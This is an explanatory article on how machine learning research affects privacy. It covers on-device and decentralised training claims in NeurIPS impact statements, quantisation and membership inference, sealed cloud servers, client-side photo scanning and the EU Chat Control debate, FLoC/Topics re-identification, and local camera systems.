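# Privacy effects of machine learning research: on-device learning, decentralised training and the surveillance risks of cheaper models

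## What do machine learning researchers say their work does to privacy?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of those examples are photographs, messages, recordings and medical files, and the finished programs process more of the same, so the way researchers build them affects people's privacy. Researchers often present two lines of work as good for privacy. One makes models small enough to run on a phone or a sensor, and the other trains a model across many machines without gathering the data in one place. Some researchers have also warned that small, cheap models make it easier to watch people, and a group that models brain scans has raised concerns about the privacy of thought.

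In these discussions, "privacy" can mean at least three things. It can mean custody, meaning who holds a person's data and whether a copy sits on a company's server. It can mean inference, meaning what someone can work out about a person from the data, including facts the person never disclosed, such as an illness guessed from a shopping list. It can also mean freedom from surveillance, meaning whether anyone is watching the person at all. A method may improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, a shop camera that recognises customers on its own chip, discards the pictures and reports only names and times to the manager does well on custody but still puts customers under surveillance. A hospital that keeps its records on a central server does worse on custody, but it need not be watching anyone.

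The fullest evidence of what researchers expect from their work dates from 2020, when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading venues, required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact" on society, both good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the official guidance as limited. The organisers did not count the statement towards the page limit, and they allowed researchers submitting theoretical work to write that they foresaw no consequences for society. They also promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement but reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, which left researchers unsure how much the statements mattered.

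### Weights, gradients and compression

Understanding researchers' privacy claims requires some knowledge of how models are trained and run. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. In each training step, the computer runs a small batch of examples through the model and measures how far the answers are from the right ones. It then calculates the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight alone changed slightly. Each weight changes from w to w − ηg, where g is its entry in the gradient and η is a step size the researcher chooses. After many thousands of such steps, the weights stay fixed and people can run the model, which means giving it a new input and getting an answer. Running a model once takes far less computation than training it, but if the model runs on a company's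 server, the input has to be sent there.

When one machine is too slow for training, several share the job. *A Decentralized Parallel Algorithm for Training Generative Adversarial Nets* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which each worker calculates a gradient on its own data and sends it to a central node. The node combines the gradients, changes the weights and sends the new weights back. The machines exchange updates, meaning gradients or changed weights, and the raw data can stay where it is. Decentralised training removes the central node. In one set-up that Liu and colleagues tested, the machines form a ring, and each one repeatedly averages its weights with those of its two neighbours, so that all of them move towards a common model. Each update is calculated from a machine's data, but the 2020 statements mostly leave out how much an update reveals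 about that data.

Model compression reduces the memory and computation a trained model needs, with little loss of accuracy. One method, pruning, sets many weights to exactly zero so that a device doesn't have to store them or multiply by them. In *Directional Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, Chao, Wang and colleagues (2020) pruned a standard image-recognition network during training until 92% of its weights were zero, and its accuracy on test images was comparable to that of the unpruned network.

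Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits than the usual 32. With one bit, a weight can only be plus or minus some shared value, and the model shrinks about 32-fold. *FleXOR* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) used less than one bit per weight. It stored 16 bits for every 20 weights and expanded them with a small fixed network of logic gates whenever the model ran, which cut storage about 40-fold. The compressed network's first guess was right for 63.8% of test photographs, compared with 69.6% for the full version.

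Even a small model may not fit on a cheap chip, because it needs working memory while it runs. In *RNNPool*, Saha, Kusupati and colleagues (2020) reduced this memory by condensing the image early in the calculation. Their face detector runs in 225 kilobytes, small enough for a microcontroller, the kind of simple chip found in household appliances. The two most accurate detectors they compared it with needed 18.75 megabytes. Their detector was less accurate, scoring 0.53 out of 1 on the hardest test images, while the better of those two scored 0.82.

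### The claims in the 2020 statements

Nanayakkara and colleagues read impact statements from the conference's 1,899 papers in random order. The first author sorted excerpts into themes, adding themes as needed, and all three met periodically to discuss the groupings. They stopped at 300 statements, when new ones were adding little, then went back over all 300 to count how many raised each theme. Privacy came up in 58 of them, or 19.3%. Because the order was random, the share across the whole conference should be within four or five percentage points of that figure. Efficiency came up in 90 statements, bias or fairness in 72, and effects on employment in 19.

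The researchers did not count how many of the 58 expected privacy to improve and how many expected it to worsen, so the quotations they chose show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

Most of the hopeful claims quoted here are about who holds the data. Chao and colleagues wrote that on-device deep learning "could replace traditional cloud computation and foster the protection of privacy". If a phone can run the model itself, photographs need not go to a server. A pruned model therefore allows an app's developer to stop collecting photographs, but the developer may go on collecting them for other reasons. Chao and colleagues' experiments covered accuracy, the share of weights removed, memory and running time, and did not test what developers do. The only harm they name in their statement is unemployment through automation.

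Liu and colleagues were more confident. Their method trains generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They wrote that decentralised algorithms like theirs "naturally preserve users' privacy" because no central node has to collect all users' information and each machine communicates only with its "trusted neighbors". The paper's experiments did not test that claim. They used public image collections spread over up to 16 processors to measure training speed and image quality, and did not examine what one machine could learn about its neighbour's data. The claim also depends on the neighbours being trustworthy, because they still receive weights shaped by the sender's data.

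In the same statement, Liu and colleagues suggested that a company could use the method to train a customer-service chatbot on records of past conversations between people. This example fits the claim poorly, because the company already holds the conversations. Spreading the training over its own machines would make it faster but would not change who holds them.

The warnings mostly concern surveillance and, like the hopes, start from low cost. Lee and colleagues wrote that their quantisation method would make useful models available on inexpensive devices, and that common concerns such as "privacy breaching and heavy surveillance" can get worse for the same reason. They work at Samsung Research, whose parent company sells the sort of device that compression makes cheaper, so the warning runs against their employer's interest and deserves some weight as an opinion. It is still only an opinion,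 and the paper has no data on who would buy such devices or what for. David Alvarez-Melis and Nicolò Fusi, whose paper measures how alike two datasets are, made the more general point that greater efficiency can have unexpected downsides, including for privacy.

Other researchers discuss what can be inferred from people's data. Sirisha Rambhatla and colleagues developed a method for breaking large tables of data into patterns, and noted that people might use it to target users by their activity. Hengtong Hu and colleagues found a way to train image classifiers with less labelling by hand. They thought it would extend existing algorithms to more applications and raise serious privacy concerns, for example about web users' online behaviour. In both cases, whoever runs the analysis may already hold the data, and then keeping it on a device or away from a central server would not help. In *Interpretable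 multi-timescale models for predicting fMRI responses to continuous natural speech*, Jain, Vo and colleagues wrote that predicting brain scans from speech may raise questions of "mental privacy".

Saha and colleagues wrote that running models on small devices reduces reliance on networks and can "help provide privacy guarantees to end-user", but that the technology could also enable cheap, low-power tracking and "intrusive surveillance by malicious actors". They concluded that the outcome depends on the user.

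Their results bear on both who holds people's data and how easily people can be watched. One of their tests was detecting whether a person is in a picture, a task meant for gadgets that wake up when someone approaches. Their method did this in about 34 kilobytes of memory, compared with 250 for the standard approach, with accuracy within 0.6 percentage points. Such a device can detect someone without sending a picture anywhere, but it is also cheap enough to put in many places. The first advantage they list is that small sensors could pick out the interesting images and send only those to the cloud, which for a sensor that looks for people would mean sending the images with people in them.

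Other details make the surveillance worry look less immediate, at least as things stood in 2020. Saha and colleagues put a face detector for classrooms and conference rooms on a real microcontroller, and it took 10.45 seconds to process one small black-and-white image, far slower than the "low-latency" tracking they warn about. The detector also finds faces without identifying them. A faster chip would fix the delay, and adding a second model that matches faces to names would make identification possible.

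Some authors doubted that their paper could make much difference either way. For example, Benjamin Biggs and colleagues argued that improving on existing tools for modelling the human body was unlikely to help anyone misuse them.

### How much weight the statements can bear

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covers the whole conference, 1,898 papers, except for one that was no longer on the website. It counts words, whereas Nanayakkara and colleagues read for meaning. "Privacy" occurs 403 times, more often than any other single word for a particular social concern, although "bias" and "biases" together occur 641 times. "Surveillance" occurs 79 times. These counts don't distinguish papers that promise to protect privacy from papers that threaten it, and one long statement can supply many of the occurrences. Still, the five-to-one gap between "privacy" and "surveillance"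 suggests that authors thought about data protection much more readily than about people being watched.

Ashurst and colleagues also compared the tone of the statements. On average, synonyms of "positive" occurred 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Words for strengths came up about twice as often as words for limitations. They rightly call these counts a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit without using any of these words. But the counts agree with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading statements, which is that some authors left out harms and others added a brief caveat at the end.

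Most authors did not spend long on the task. The average statement had 169 words, and about one paper in ten opted out by declaring the question not applicable. The paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a statement of 4,337 words. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Of those who had, the great majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed that reviewers had ignored it. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Others valued being made to think about consequences. The survey was small and open to anyone who came across it online, so its percentages are rough.

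The statements record what authors expected, or were willing to put in print, and none quoted here rests on a measurement of privacy before and after anyone used the method. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought that most authors wrote their statements near the end of the project, since the statements describe the impact of finished work. A privacy benefit in a statement is therefore weak evidence even that the authors designed the method with privacy in mind. The statements are more useful as testable hypotheses from people who know the techniques well: that on-device processing keeps data from other parties, that decentralised training does the same, and that cheaper models help people who want to carry out surveillance.

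NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year and replaced it with a checklist on responsible research. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the 2021 organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question on the checklist was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could now put this discussion anywhere in the paper, and it counted towards the page limit, though they got an extra page. Ashurst and colleagues warned that this would make it harder to follow what researchers say about the effects of their work.

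NeurIPS has kept the checklist but tells authors that they need no separate section on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2025). The broader impacts question now covers positive as well as negative effects, and a short answer is enough. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026), a paper on models that divide images into objects, answers "No" on the ground that any impact is indirect and depends on how others deploy such models. *ARA* (2026), a paper on software that checks whether research is reproducible, answers "Yes", with one line on how the software could help overworked reviewers and another on its implications for peer review.

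Other large conferences, including those for computer vision and language processing, have introduced similar requirements, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024). ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language processing conferences, asks authors whether they discussed the risks of their work. Its examples list surveillance under harmful uses and privacy as a separate consideration.

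## What does running a model on the user's own device protect?

Apple researchers Hohman, Kery and colleagues wrote in *Model Compression in Practice* (2024) that with on-device machine learning "a user's personal data never leaves their device", a stronger privacy claim than Chao and colleagues made in 2020. This is true of the calculation, but whether it is true of the whole app depends on what else the app does. On-device processing also does not protect the people whose data trained the model.

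### One message, two routes

Suppose someone asks their phone to summarise a message from a friend. If the app uses a cloud service, the phone encrypts the message and sends it to a company's server. The network operator can tell which company the phone contacted, when, and roughly how much data it sent, but can't read the text. The server then decrypts the message, because in practice models need readable data, and sends back the model's summary.

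Once a company's server decrypts a message, its privacy depends on how well the company protects it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief on the company's own servers, lists ways data can leak from such a system. An employee may abuse their access, for example by using an IP address to pick out one person's traffic. A bug may send user data to a log or monitoring tool, and an attacker may exploit a flaw in the operating system.

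If an app summarises a message with a local model, the phone loads the weights from its own storage, runs the model and shows the summary. Nobody outside the phone receives a new copy of the message.

| Who might see the message | Cloud service | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator | Sees that the phone used the service, but not the text | Sees nothing of the request |
| Provider | Has the text while the model runs, and longer if it keeps a copy | Has nothing, unless the app reports back |
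| Provider's staff | Can read whatever their access rights and the logs allow | Can read only what the app reports |
| Courts | Can order the provider to hand over stored copies | Have to go to the phone, or to whoever else holds the message |
| Thieves | Can break into the provider or steal the phone | Can steal the phone |
| Other apps on the phone | Can read what the phone's permissions allow | Can read what the phone's permissions allow |

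The gain is largest when the message was already well protected. If it came through an end-to-end encrypted app, only the friend and the recipient could read it. A cloud summary would give a third party a copy, which a local model avoids. But a local model can't make the message more private than it was, because the friend still has it, and so does anyone the friend forwarded it to.

### Making the model fit

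The weights have to fit in the phone's memory alongside everything else the phone is doing, and quantisation is a common way to achieve that. Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, give a commonly used formula:

q = round(x / Δ) + z, where Δ = (x_max − x_min) / (2^b − 1)

Here x is the original weight, b is the number of bits, and q is the whole number that the phone stores instead of x. Δ is the gap between neighbouring values that the stored numbers can represent, and z is the whole number that stands for zero. To use the weight, the phone converts q back by calculating (q − z) × Δ.

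Suppose the weights in one part of a model run from −0.7 to 0.8. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, from 0 to 15, so Δ is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1, and z is 7. A weight of 0.33 is stored as round(3.3) + 7 = 10, which the phone converts back to 0.3. Two bits can represent only four whole numbers, so Δ grows to 0.5 and the same weight comes back as 0.5. The rounding error has risen from 0.03 to 0.17. Errors of the smaller size often do little harm, but errors of the larger size can ruin a model.

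A model with 3.8 billion weights takes about 15.2 GB at 32 bits, because each weight fills four bytes. At 4 bits per weight, it takes 1.9 GB, plus a little for the step sizes. Engineers can round the weights after training, or during training so that the model adapts to the loss of precision.

In June 2026 Apple described two language models that run on its devices, both compressed by the second method. The smaller has 3 billion weights. The larger has 20 billion, which would fill about 10 GB at 4 bits each, too much for most phones to hold in working memory. The device therefore keeps the whole model in flash storage and loads between 1 and 4 billion weights into memory at a time, depending on the request. Apple offers the larger model only on its most capable chips and uses it for tasks including dictation and more natural synthetic voices.

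Personal computers can hold larger models. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) write in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* that consumer chips now run openly available models with 1 billion to 128 billion weights. A 9-billion-weight model takes 4.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, which fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. A 122-billion-weight model takes about 122 GB at 8 bits per weight, so it needs a machine like the most expensive desktops on their list, which have 128 GB.

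### What stays exposed

An app can run its model locally and still send telemetry, which is data about how people use the app, to its maker. If the maker is careless, this data can include the content of a request. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a review of the AI system behind WhatsApp by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that the user's device could log sensitive data about AI requests. The reviewers rated the problem low in severity.

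The device can also send the result of a local calculation to someone else. If the friend's message mentions a new prescription and the assistant looks up the side effects, the search company learns the name of the drug, even though the message stayed on the phone.

Anyone holding the unlocked phone can read both the message and the summary, and malicious software may be able to as well. Many chips have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the rest of the device's software can't read. But *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of security on small devices, notes that phones and sensors usually have little of this protected memory, so most designs run only part of the model inside it. How well the protected area resists physical tampering also varies between devices. Repairs are slower than in the cloud, because a company can update a central server far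 more easily than many scattered devices (Wang, Tang and colleagues, *Empowering Edge Intelligence*, 2025).

Running a model on the user's device doesn't protect the people whose data trained it. They may never have owned the phone, and the weights that the company copies onto every device contain traces of their data. Apple lists its training sources as public information, licensed and purchased data, open datasets, dedicated studies and synthetic data, and says that it doesn't train on its users' private data or their interactions. That promise doesn't cover what anyone, customer or not, has written on a public web page.

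### Membership inference on compressed models

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones. If a model was trained only on records of patients with a certain illness, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the illness.

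Putting a model on a device can make it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. With a cloud model, an attacker can usually only send in examples and look at the answers. An attacker who extracts the weights from a phone can also inspect the model's internal calculations, including the gradient that a suspected training record produces.

Rounding the weights might blur these traces, so some researchers have proposed quantisation as a defence. Fu and colleagues tested the idea in October 2026. They trained image classifiers and models for tabular data, compressed them with six quantisation methods, and ran eight membership inference attacks on the results. Six of the attacks used only the model's answers, and the other two also used its internal calculations. The main measure was how often an attack correctly identified whether a record had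 been used in training, and random guessing would be right about half the time.

Quantising to 8 bits made almost no difference to the attacks' accuracy, and quantising to 4 bits usually made little. In one test, on a standard network trained to sort pictures into 100 categories, the strongest attack was right 89.0% of the time against the original network and between 83.9% and 88.5% of the time against the 4-bit versions from five of the six quantisation methods. The sixth method reduced this to 78.5%, still far better than guessing.

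The one clear exception at 4 bits was a smaller network designed for phones and trained on a different set of pictures, against which most attacks were right only 50% to 60% of the time. Fu and colleagues traced the difference to the networks' confidence. Quantisation made the smaller network about as unsure of its training pictures as of new ones, whereas the larger network was still more confident about its training pictures. A developer can't assume either outcome without testing the particular model.

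At 2 bits, most attacks did little better than guessing, but the models were no longer useful. With two of the quantisation methods, the 100-category network correctly classified only about 1% of its own training pictures, the same as chance. The attacks failed because quantisation had erased most of what the network had learned, including about the training pictures.

Fu and colleagues combined quantisation with three techniques that make models reveal less about their training data. The combination protected people only slightly better than the techniques alone, and it reduced accuracy further. They also mention recent attacks that compare the answers of the full-size and compressed versions of the same model, which is possible when a company releases both.

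These experiments used small models that don't generate language, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against the model that summarises a message. The experiments are better evidence on whether rounding weights to 4 or 8 bits protects privacy by itself, which it didn't in most of the cases tested.

### OpenJarvis, a local assistant

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built OpenJarvis, free software that runs a personal assistant on the user's own computer. It can draw on more than 25 sources, including Gmail, calendars, Apple Health and iMessage, and can send messages through WhatsApp, Slack and other services. Its designers say that in ordinary use the model, the assistant's memory, its records of past tasks and its telemetry all stay on the device, which they call privacy by architecture.

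Data still leaves the device whenever the assistant fetches something from an outside service or calls an outside tool, and the sample set-up for a small desktop computer has web search switched on. The software scans outgoing queries for personal details and passwords.

The other exception is an optional tuning stage, in which a large cloud model reads records of the assistant's past work and suggests improvements. Users choose which kinds of record to send, and the software removes identifying details first. Removing names and account numbers helps, but a description of a colleague's divorce may still identify the colleague. A user who wants to send nothing can use a larger local model for the tuning, but the main experiments didn't include that option, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

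Running a model on the user's device doesn't determine who decides what it looks for. The same paper warns that someone could use this design for surveillance or stalking by installing it without the user's informed consent. OpenJarvis requires permission before connecting to each account, logs queries that combine several accounts, and doesn't let one user search another's stored data. These safeguards are weakest against an abusive partner with access to the unlocked computer, who can grant the permissions and may be able to read the log.

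### Why hard requests still go to servers

Small models are worse at difficult work. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a large cloud model, with an openly available model of 9 billion weights in two existing assistants, scores on two sets of assistant tasks fell by between 25 and 39 percentage points. Much of that loss came from instructions and settings written for the larger model, and reworking them cut the loss to between 5.6 and 16.5 points. The largest remaining losses were on questions that need web searches and several steps of reasoning. Their best local model came within 3.2 points of Claude Opus 4.6 on average across eight tests, but it has 122 billion weights.

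Companies that sell phones have drawn the same conclusion. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) announced Google's new cloud system, explaining that some AI features need more computing power than a phone has. One of his examples, similar to the message summary, is Google's Recorder app, which uses the servers to summarise transcripts in more languages. Apple uses its largest server model for complex reasoning and for tasks in which the model operates other software.

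### Sealed servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, and Google's Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, are meant to protect a request on a server as well as if it had stayed on the phone. Both depend on attestation, in which a chip in the server uses a key that authenticates the hardware to sign a statement identifying the exact software running there. Whoever checks the signature can withhold data unless the software is the approved version.

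Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine its design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system handles a request. The phone encrypts the request with a public key that came with its software. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address. Google's key store will decrypt the request only for a server whose attestation has passed a check by Borg Prime, the central system that manages work on Google's network. The request then passes through trusted execution environments to Google's AI chips. The servers hold it in working memory for as short a time as possible and never write it to disk.

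The phone relies on Google's internal systems to check the server's software instead of checking it directly. Google publishes digital fingerprints of that software, and as of November 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. Pixel owners can see in their phone's network log when a request has gone to these servers.

Apple restricts its own devices to server software that it has cryptographically approved, and it publishes that software so that researchers can inspect it. Apple also requires that servers keep nothing after answering, that technical barriers enforce its promises, that no administrator have special access while a request is running, and that an attacker be unable to single out one user. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the largest model would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres,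 with the full set of protections arriving gradually over the summer.

If these designs work, an administrator can't browse through messages, and a court that asks for last month's requests will find that the company has none. But Anderson and colleagues judged that Google had sharply limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The company could have Borg Prime approve altered software that copies the data elsewhere. Some such power is unavoidable, because the chip must process readable data and its maker could build in a way to extract that data. Cryptography that lets a computer calculate on encrypted data would remove the problem in principle, but Anderson and colleagues say that running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks such methods can handle.

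NCC Group also found that, under certain conditions, someone who studied the timing of traffic through Google's relay might be able to work out who had sent a request. It rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that its large number of users makes it difficult to match requests to people. The review did not cover the trusted hardware from the chipmaker AMD or the phone apps that use the system. In WhatsApp's comparable system, Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high in severity. One of those was that the system didn't guarantee that an attestation was recent, so an old one might pass as new.

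The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server fits a small device between its processor and memory. According to SecurityWeek, the attack can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. It can also undermine NVIDIA's equivalent for AI chips, so that a model appears protected when it isn't. The attacker must also have taken over the core of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). These requirements put the attack out of reach of an ordinary remote hacker.

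Whoever runs the data centre can still reach data processed on secure cloud hardware. Chipmakers gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, so customers have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. Apple's expansion into Google's data centres uses the kind of Intel and NVIDIA hardware that the TEE.fail attack targets. Apple says it doesn't rely on that hardware alone. It keeps a tamper-evident record of every machine in the system, and it requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers for the components that could leak user data.

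## Can software that keeps data on the device still be used to watch people?

Software that keeps data on the device can still be used to watch people if someone other than the owner decides what it looks for and receives the results. When a phone summarises a message for its owner, the owner asks for the summary and is the only one who sees it. The same phone could compare the message with a list supplied by a government and report any match to the police, even though the comparison also happens on the phone.

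Keeping data on the device still limits what a server can leak or reuse. Apple, Google and the builders of a 2026 camera system all relied on that advantage, but they let someone other than the person being analysed decide what to look for.

### Apple's plan to match photos

In client-side scanning, software on a person's device checks the device's contents for material chosen by someone else. In August 2021 Apple announced such a system for iPhones in the United States. It would check only photos that the owner was uploading to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compare them with known images of child sexual abuse.

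The comparison used hashes, which are short numbers calculated from files. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to give a picture the same number even after someone had resized or recompressed it. Every iPhone would carry a table of hashes of known abuse images, encrypted so that the phone's owner couldn't read it. Apple said it would include a hash only if at least two child-protection organisations under different governments had supplied it.

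For each photo, the phone would create a "safety voucher" containing a low-resolution copy, encrypted in two layers, and upload it with the photo. Apple's server could remove the first layer only if the photo's hash matched an entry in the table, and the phone would not receive the result. Each match would give the server one piece of the key to the second layer. With about 30 pieces, the server could rebuild the key, and Apple's staff would then look at the copies of the matching photos and report confirmed cases to the American clearing house for such reports.

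The threshold of 30 matches was meant to prevent false accusations. Apple assumed, cautiously, that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million, so someone with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average and would almost never reach 30 by accident. But the calculation doesn't cover images deliberately made to match. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated images with the same hash. Apple replied that a second check on its servers, followed by human review, would catch such images.

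The photos were already going to iCloud, so the vouchers were the only extra data the plan would send from the phone. Apple and the child-protection organisations chose the list, and Apple set the threshold. Owners could avoid the scan by switching off iCloud Photos, but they couldn't inspect the list.

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), fourteen computer security specialists objected to the whole approach. They saw it as mass interception carried out on people's own devices, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They argued that a hash table works the same way whatever pictures went into it, so a government could demand that Apple add political images, and owners could not tell. The restriction to iCloud uploads was also Apple's choice, and a software update could lift it. They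 added that scanning software gives attackers a new target, and that offenders could learn to alter images so that they no longer match.

Child-protection groups reply that hash matching protects everyone else's privacy. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, said in November 2025 that companies already match known images successfully and without intruding on users' privacy. ECLAG and DOT Europe (2026), which represent child-protection groups and online companies respectively, also call the existing detection systems "privacy-preserving". This is fair with respect to custody, since a company learns very little about a picture from a hash that matches nothing, but it doesn't address the objection about who controls the list.

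The groups' stronger argument is that detection finds offenders. According to the European Commission's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse start with reports from online service providers. That figure supports detection in general, but it doesn't show how much scanning people's phones would add.

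Apple postponed its plan to check photos on users' devices for known child sexual abuse images in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, pressed the company to revive it. Apple replied by repeating the critics' main point, that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

Apple kept another feature from the same announcement, Communication Safety, which checks images in a child's messages for nudity and warns the child. It also runs on the phone, but it doesn't report what it finds to Apple or the police. A commenter quoted by the software developer Michael Tsai wrote that Communication Safety tries to stop children sending and receiving nude pictures, whereas the European plan for scanning messages is meant to catch adults who share abuse images (Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*).

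### The European Union's proposal on messages

A provider can scan ordinary messages on its own servers. It can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so anyone who wants to scan those has to do it on the sender's or recipient's device, which is called client-side scanning. The European Commission's 2022 draft law against child sexual abuse included client-side scanning for this reason. The European Parliament rejected it, and the member states did too after years of negotiation (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

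While negotiations on the permanent law continue, a temporary one lets providers scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. An earlier version lapsed in April 2026 after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, and the EU adopted a replacement in July that runs until April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan messages under it. The replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend the exclusion to client-side scanning, which reads a message before the phone encrypts it.

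The preamble to the July law describes even voluntary detection as an interference with the privacy rights of all users. Scanning is voluntary for the provider, but the people who send the messages have no choice. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, similarly objected that mass surveillance without grounds for suspicion doesn't become compatible with the rule of law just because it is voluntary for providers.

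By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well. A leaked document published on 1 December put that in doubt. It showed the Irish government, which chairs the member states' talks until the end of the year, proposing to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, but several important points were still unsettled as of 2 December. Without a deal, the temporary law stays in force.

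At least nine governments want providers to be able to search for known abuse images, new ones, and adults grooming children. The Parliament wants searches limited to known images and particular users, with a judge's approval. New images are harder to detect because there is no hash to match, so a model has to judge what each picture shows. More than 500 scientists wrote in September 2025 that no machine-learning algorithm can do this without a large number of errors (Breyer, in *'Danger to Democracy'*). If people sent a billion pictures a day and a model wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day, each of which could put an innocent person's private photo in front of a reviewer.

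The same letter argued that on-device detection "inherently undermines the protections that end-to-end encryption is designed to guarantee". On the other side, the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety online is at risk unless negotiators agree "without delay" (O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of Germans about client-side scanning in *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use and Tax Evasion in Germany*. Most would accept it against child abuse or terrorism, but support fell sharply for other crimes. Only about 20% of supporters had no worries about abuse of the system. For many respondents, support depended on what the software searched for, which a phone's owner can't check.

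### Advertising profiles computed in the browser

For decades, advertising companies have tracked people across the web with third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on many sites. The company builds a profile of the user on its own servers. In 2021 Google tested a replacement called Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which moved the profiling into its Chrome browser.

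Google tested a system it had designed on a small share of Chrome users without asking them first. Each week, Chrome turned the list of sites a person had visited into a short number, with similar lists getting similar numbers. It then put the browser in a cohort with at least 2,000 others whose numbers were close. The browsing history stayed on the computer, but any participating site could ask for the cohort's number.

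One cohort number can't single out a person among 2,000, but the number could change every week, and few people who share a cohort one week will also share the next three. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on the Web*, ran FLoC on browsing records from more than 90,000 American devices. They estimated that the sequence of numbers would uniquely identify more than half of the users after three weeks and more than 95% after four. A tracker could then recognise a person across sites, which FLoC was supposed to prevent. The study did not find that cohorts significantly exposed people's race or income, which critics had also feared.

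Google replaced FLoC with Topics, which revealed less. Chrome sorted the sites a person visited into a few hundred subjects, such as fitness, and picked the top five each week. A site that requested topics received at most three, one for each of the last three weeks, and 5% of the time Chrome substituted a random one. Users could see their topics, delete them or switch the feature off.

Topics made re-identification harder but still possible. *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2023) simulated two websites that collect topics over many weeks and try to match their visitors. In a pool of 1,000 users, the chance of a correct match reached 15–17%. Matching would be harder for a real site with millions of visitors, though the site could also use other details of the browser.

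In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire Topics and most of the related technologies, citing low adoption rather than the privacy studies. It had already abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, so advertising companies can still use them to collect more about Chrome users than Topics allowed.

Chrome's prompt for Topics, which invited Europeans to "turn on an ad privacy feature", also showed how a privacy label can obscure who benefits. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint, arguing that people who agreed thought they were blocking tracking when they were consenting to tracking by the browser itself. Google defended Topics as an improvement on third-party cookies. Both claims can be true, because Topics sent out less data than cookies did but still existed to help advertisers target people.

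### Cameras that send only words

People who walk past a camera usually can't change its settings, as a phone's owner can, and they may not know what it does with their image. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system designed with careful attention to who holds the data. It runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with an added chip that speeds up image recognition.

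The chip checks about 15 frames a second for 80 kinds of object, including people. The software discards each picture after processing it. A second program compares the objects found in each frame with those in the previous one and reports five kinds of event: a person arriving in an empty scene, the last person leaving, a change in the number of people, an object appearing, and an object disappearing. It ignores repeats of the same event within five seconds.

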